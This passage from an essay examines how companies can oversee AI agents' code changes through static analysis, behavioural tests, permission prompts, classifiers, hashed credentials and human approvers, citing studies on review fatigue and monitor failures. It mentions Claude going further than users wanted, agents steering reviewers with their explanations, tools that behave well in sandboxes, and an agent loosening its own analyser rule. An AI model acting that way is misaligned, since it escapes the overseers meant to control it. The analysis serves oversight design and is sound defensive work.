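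The rate of missed attacks is less reassuring. Lamb and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 93.5% on hundreds of labelled changes, which is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless ones passed. A system that passed every harmless change could reach 93.5% while catching only 87% of the malicious ones (2 × 93.5 − 100). The system did catch every malicious commit in a collection of known attacks on JavaScript packages. The 0.03% false-alarm rate can't come from a few hundred changes, because a single false alarm among fewer than 1,000 would exceed 0.1%. It presumably reflects months of use on the company's own code. Datadog now offers the system to customers, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked these numbers.

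The system also tests for malice rather than for the new capabilities that a sign-off rule covers. "Benign" would be the correct label for "Support for more languages", yet that revision meets all three triggers. The ticket company would have to ask its model about new capabilities and measure the error rates again.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that fixed rules determine the final classification, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules check again. This is because the model reads the untrusted material behind the request, which could lead it to rate the risk as low. In the ticket service, the maintenance agent writes the code, comments and description that the reviewer would read. CSIS reports that attempts to manipulate coding assistants often succeed, and that many defences stop fewer than half of sophisticated attempts.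 Fixed rules also give the same answer every time, which a model may not do.

This is a reason to let the model stop a change but not release one that the analyser has stopped. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) instead lets a model overrule a scanner by deciding which of its findings are false alarms, and tests this design on 2,740 Java cases. That makes sense for a long list of possible bugs, where a wrong dismissal leaves one bug unfixed, but with sign-off it would mean that no person ever considers the new capability. The model can still save the approver time by explaining each flag and putting the doubtful ones first.

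### Traffic, logs and behavioural tests

A network log records which hosts the service contacted, whatever code, prompt or model caused the request, so it is the natural check on the analyser. If the log shows a host that the analyser didn't predict, the company has found a false negative and can look for the missing arrow. Running the program has also helped in vulnerability scanning. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite studies of Eclipse Steady, a tool that combines code analysis with test runs. The combination was needed to establish reachability in 7.9% of the cases with reachable vulnerable code in one study, and 11.7% in a later one.

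A log comes too late for sign-off unless the company also blocks unapproved hosts. Encrypted traffic usually shows where the data went and how much was sent, but not what it contained, so the log would show the translation company's host but not whether the text included a card number.

Of these methods, only behavioural tests can show the effect of a new prompt or model before it reaches customers. The company keeps a fixed set of tickets and bug reports, runs the agents on it in an isolated copy of the service, and records every tool call and attempted connection. After a change, it runs the set again and compares the records. If an agent now tries to reach a translation site, the approver can see this in the records rather than guess it from the wording of the prompt.

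The tests need to be fairly large, because models don't behave the same way every time. If the new prompt leads to an unwanted connection in 1% of tasks, a run of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 tasks. Nobody could run these tests for 30,000 changes a day, but the company could run them whenever the prompt, the tools or the model changes. A clean result shows only what the agent did with those tasks, and next month's tickets may be different.

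### How far to trust code analysis for each trigger

**New external dependencies** are what code analysis detects best. When it reports a new host with a call path, an engineer can check the path in minutes. A finding of no new hosts is less reliable, especially in Python and JavaScript, so the company should also block unapproved hosts and compare the traffic log with the analyser's predictions. For an agent with a command line or a browser, the company has to rely almost entirely on the block.

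Software can detect every edit to the weights, tests and judge prompts in the **scoring logic** if they are in locked files, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this. It can trace the records used to compute the score less reliably, because they may pass through a database or a function chosen at run time. If a provider updates the judge model, the company's code doesn't change, so static analysis won't detect the update. The company can catch many such changes by rescoring the same old replies every week and investigating if the scores move by more than their usual variation.

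**Unlogged channels** are the hardest for static analysis to detect. Analysis is a good way to enforce a logging rule on the company's own code, but it can't find a channel that agents improvise elsewhere. If the analyser finds no unlogged channel in the ticket service, the approver can conclude only that nobody has built one in the code it could follow. The people and software monitoring the agents as they run have to check whether the agents have found one themselves.

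## The case against relying on human sign-off

After software flags a change, somebody has to read the request and be willing to refuse it. Sceptics think this is the weakest step in sign-off. They argue that people who approve many requests stop reading them, and that the number of AI-written changes is growing faster than the number of people who could review them.

### More changes than reviewers

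In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the records but took no part in the analysis.

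It reached its target in the tenth month. By then the volume of changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each had about twice as much to read. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

People also commented less often on the changes they still reviewed. The share of these changes that drew a written comment fell from roughly 44% at the start to 31% by the end. As a share of all changes, those with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

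The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise afterwards, which could support the view that human review was never worth much. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss incidents, maintainability and untraced defects. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited AI tools.

Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations and finds that people formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators" (presumably people who run many agents at once), the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to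 below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged changes that people wrote with AI drew no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted work approved faster than core members did, when one would want the reverse.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those surveyed, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Similarly, 56% agreed that review drained them more than before, while 24% disagreed. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. One interviewee complained that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Developers who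 used AI to help them review did not find it any easier to keep up. These are self-reports, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, so the most frustrated developers may be over-represented.

### What happens to permission prompts

Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue by itself, because most commands are harmless. Users' settings are stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

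Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

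The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making automatic mode the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so 13.6% is probably lower than the figure would be for an engineer protecting her own employer's customers. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline over a session, because it stayed the same throughout, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the beginning.

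The classifier also has weaknesses. In the earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that automatic mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

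### The price of a false flag

Suppose the ticket company's agents submit 1,000 changes a week and 20 of them meet a trigger. A detector finds 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. That produces 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of the flags are correct. Reviewing all 67 at 15 minutes each takes nearly 17 hours a week.

Halving the false-positive rate to 2.5% removes about 24 reviews and saves more than six hours. The next table keeps detection at 90% and changes only the false-positive rate.

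| False-positive rate | False flags | All flags | Share that are real | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 67 | 27% | 16.8 |
| 2.5% | 24.5 | 42.5 | 42% | 10.6 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 27.8 | 65% | 7.0 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 20 | 90% | 5.0 |

At Anthropic's 30,000 changes a day, the first row would mean about 2,010 flags a day and full-time work for 63 people. The second row would still require 40 people.

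The hours spent reviewing flags are a smaller problem than the effect of false flags on the approver's attention. When nearly three flags in four are mistakes, she will learn to expect a mistake. The chance that sign-off stops a bad change is the chance that the detector flags it multiplied by the chance that she then refuses it. If she were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, that would be 0.9 × 0.136, or about 12%, and a perfect detector would raise it only to 13.6%. If she refused half of the bad changes she saw, sign-off would stop 45% of bad changes even with the imperfect detector. A company in this position should spend its next month on the approver's requests and workload before it tries to find the last two triggers.

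### How an AI laboratory reviews its agents' work

AI companies already limit what people have to review. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that uses a coding agent on its own software. Automated monitors flag suspicious activity, other software then filters and summarises this activity, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. Separately, a person ordinarily reviews the agent's code before it is merged into the codebase, and usually has to approve any command not on an approved list.

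Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic AI company from public documents, such as safety frameworks, risk reports and companies' own posts about monitoring, and filled some gaps with assumptions. They did not observe a laboratory at work, and they say the reconstruction should not be read as a description of any particular developer. They therefore identify places where such an arrangement could fail, but offer no evidence of how often it does.

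Relying on human sign-off can leave some changes unreviewed, because the published controls exclude some categories of code and there may be too few human reviewers for the volume of changes. Monitoring also happens after a session ends, so a warning may reach the reviewer after she has merged the code.

The most important finding for sign-off is that the agent's explanation of its change shapes what the reviewer looks for in the code. If the explanation says the revision adds support for more languages, she looks for signs that it does and finds them. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this happens to careful reviewers with plenty of time as well as to hurried ones, which would mean that a lighter workload cannot fix it.

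### Protected parts and model reviewers

Some developers would rather use the approver's time elsewhere. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own program while other AI models monitor it. Its owner chooses how much it may change. In the strictest mode, it can't edit its own code. In the middle mode, it can make ordinary edits but can't change the files that govern it. In the loosest, it can edit protected files too, subject to review. In every mode, the agent may not delete the core of its written "constitution".

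For each change, software runs some fixed checks and computes a fingerprint of the proposed edit. A panel of models then reviews the edit against the constitution, and the edit can't pass if there are too few reviewers. Software then computes the fingerprint again, and if anything has changed since the review began, the approval is void. The spending limit and the emergency stop sit outside the part that the agent can rewrite. This extends the idea behind Ganesan's locked scorer to the whole agent.

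One such agent, called Hope, ran for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to itself. The records include 1,522 reviewed attempts, and the reviewing models blocked 63.5% of those in the recent period. They were clearly more selective than the users of Claude Code seem to have been. But Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how many of the blocked changes were bad, or how many bad ones passed. They acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots, and that one setting skips the review of how an edit fits with the rest of the program.

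Hope's numbers are also quite small. A person spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,522 attempts could have read them all in about two hours and 20 minutes a day. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can keep working under strict automated review, but the number of attempts did not make human review impractical.

### Credentials tied to a configuration

Another approach makes an agent's old permissions expire automatically when its configuration changes. A company can tie the agent's credentials to a hash of the whole configuration, which is a short string computed from the files that changes if any character in them changes.

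The ticket company would compute a hash from the maintenance agent's code, prompts, tool list, settings and model version, and issue a mail credential valid only with that hash. A gateway outside the agent's control would recompute the hash whenever the agent tried to use the credential. If the hashes differed, the mail connection would stop working until somebody re-authorized the agent.

Hashing is attractive because it can detect a change without interpreting it. Any edit changes the hash, including the run-time calls and prompt edits that an analyser misses.

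But correcting a spelling mistake also changes the hash. In the example of 1,000 weekly changes, a hash of everything would require 1,000 re-authorizations and 250 hours of review to catch the 20 changes that matter. The company could let automated tests re-authorize most of them, or leave ordinary code out of the hash and include only the prompts, tools, permissions and model. Either way, it has to decide which changes need a person's attention, which is what a list of triggers was meant to do. The hash also stays the same if a provider changes its own servers.

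A hash would still be useful as a backstop for a small number of powerful credentials, such as one that can issue refunds.

### Judging actions by their effects

The most direct alternative to sign-off on changes is an automated decision on every action. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a command's text often doesn't show what it will do. In their example, a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The same command deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code and its whole history in another, because each project's own script determines what is removed.

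Their system, Caper, finds out by trying:

1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record of what happened into a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, the results stand. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

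Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that also destroyed something. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and 1.0% of the harmless versions were blocked. When the same model had to decide without the report of effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous ones.

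Wu and colleagues also tested Claude Code's automatic mode, which left harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced that to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the same change reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. They ran the automatic mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so this is not quite a test of Anthropic's product. But it does show why the 89% from Anthropic's experiment may not carry over to other dangers, since the commands in that experiment were obviously dangerous, unlike the ones here.

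Caper would probably stop the maintenance agent from sending a ticket to an unfamiliar translation site, because the attempted connection would appear in the report. No trigger for code changes can do that. But Caper judges only shell commands, so it would miss an agent that edits the scoring weights directly in a file, and the damage from those weights appears over weeks. A single trial run can also miss a tool that waits until Friday to act or behaves well when it detects a sandbox. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against an attacker who tries to fool it, and they recommend human review for high-stakes actions.

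### What a person adds

A company could combine these methods and hold very few changes for human approval. There are still good reasons to have a person sign off on some of them.

The first reason to keep human sign-off is responsibility, since a classifier can't be held accountable for a decision. Surapani and colleagues argue that each consequential action should trace back to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably manage all three. If the ticket service sends a customer's medical details to the translation company, the customer can reasonably ask who allowed it. But naming an approver who had 15 seconds and an unreadable report lets the company blame someone without helping the customer.

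The approver may also have information that the software lacks, such as that a contract forbids sending tickets abroad or that the company plans to drop the translation provider next month. Newman and colleagues found that 71% of developers agreed they now spend more of their review on questions such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This knowledge helps only if people apply it in time. One interviewee in the same study described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the code.

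The sceptics' figures come mostly from people who face many small, similar requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. These rejections show that people read the plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones, since some rejections must be matters of taste. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* similarly reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong.

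Making fewer requests would not be enough to make human sign-off reliable, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Sign-off on capabilities also has to differ from a permission prompt in other ways, most importantly in what the approver sees. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on capability sign-off.

### What the approver needs to see

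The order in which a reviewer sees the material probably matters as much as its content. If an agent's explanation affects what she notices, she should see the evidence first. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages before its classifier judges an action, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The ticket company could do something similar by showing its reviewer the change in capabilities and asking for her first opinion before showing her the agent's reasons.

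For "Support for more languages", the first page should tell her:

- what the service could do before, and what it could do afterwards
- what it did in a trial run, including any connection it attempted
- which parts of the code the analyser could not follow
- which employee wants the change, and why
- what the company could not undo if the change went wrong

A request for sign-off should be short. On the tasks with hidden harm, Wu and colleagues' approver did best when it read only the command and the report of its effects. Harm then occurred in 1.0% of the tasks, compared with 7.8% when it also read the whole conversation. The approver was a model and the difference is only about seven tasks, but a busy engineer is unlikely to be better than a model at ignoring irrelevant pages.

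Her approval should apply to one exact version. The company can use the fingerprint from Ouroboros, so that any edit after she begins reading cancels the approval. Otherwise an agent could add a new host unnoticed while fixing a typo after sign-off.

### Who may approve

The approver should not be the author of the change, an agent acting for the author, or a manager whose launch depends on it. The last of these was a worry about Meta's product teams. The employee who asked for more languages should answer questions about the request, but someone else should decide whether to approve it.

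She also has to understand what is at stake. Someone responsible for customers' data could sensibly approve the translation service, but the new scoring weights need someone who knows what a good reply looks like. The people Newman and colleagues interviewed used to decide how closely to read a change based on its author's experience and record. That no longer works when they can't tell how much of the change the author has read, so approvers should not read less closely because a respected colleague submitted the request.

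The number of requests each reviewer handles needs a limit. If the company decides that one person can properly review 20 a week, the table above shows that it needs a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. Until the rate is that low, some changes will have to wait. The delays will annoy people, but without a limit, reviewers would have to keep up with however many requests arrive. At the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals were more common when the number of changes grew faster than the number of reviewers.

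The company can measure whether its approvers are paying attention by copying Anthropic's experiment. It occasionally plants a request that any careful reader would refuse, set up so that the change can't take effect even if approved. The results should be interpreted cautiously, because an approver who refuses all ten planted requests might still catch only about three-quarters of such requests. Someone with a 74% catch rate would refuse all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

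### Changes to the rule itself

Suppose the maintenance agent submits a revision called "Reduce noise in the analyser" that marks the translation library as safe, so the analyser stops inspecting it. The revision contacts no new host and opens no channel, and it is debatable whether it changes scoring logic. If it goes through, the dependency trigger will never fire for that library again. One unreviewed edit to the rule can therefore have the same effect as many unreviewed edits to the service.

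Users, like the agent, have a reason to loosen the rule. Claude Code's users wrote broad exceptions, presumably because the prompts annoyed them. Carlucci and colleagues describe how the same pressure could affect a whole company. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, someone removes a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable but reduces control. The public documents Carlucci and colleagues studied list the controls that enforce these policies but nobody who keeps the policies up to date.

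The ticket company should give its rule an owner and add a clause such as this:

> Two people who did not request a change must sign off on it if it could let through a revision that the current rule would stop. This includes changes to the triggers, the detector and its settings, the list of approvers, and this clause, as well as any edit to the approved baseline outside ordinary sign-off. The rule in force at the time of the request determines what approval the change needs.

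The last sentence prevents a revision from relaxing the rule and then passing under the relaxed version. Similarly, Ouroboros's constitution requires a separate review of the plan before the agent changes the limits of its own review.

Tightening the rule should be much easier than loosening it. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published frameworks name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. An on-call engineer should be able to add a trigger or suspend a permission immediately. The owner can review the change the next day, since a badly worded trigger could send approvers too many false flags.

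Before the two people agree to loosen a rule, software can apply the proposed version to the last three months of changes and list those that the old rule stopped but the new one would let through. If the approvers refused any of them, the person proposing the new wording should have to explain why those changes would now be acceptable.
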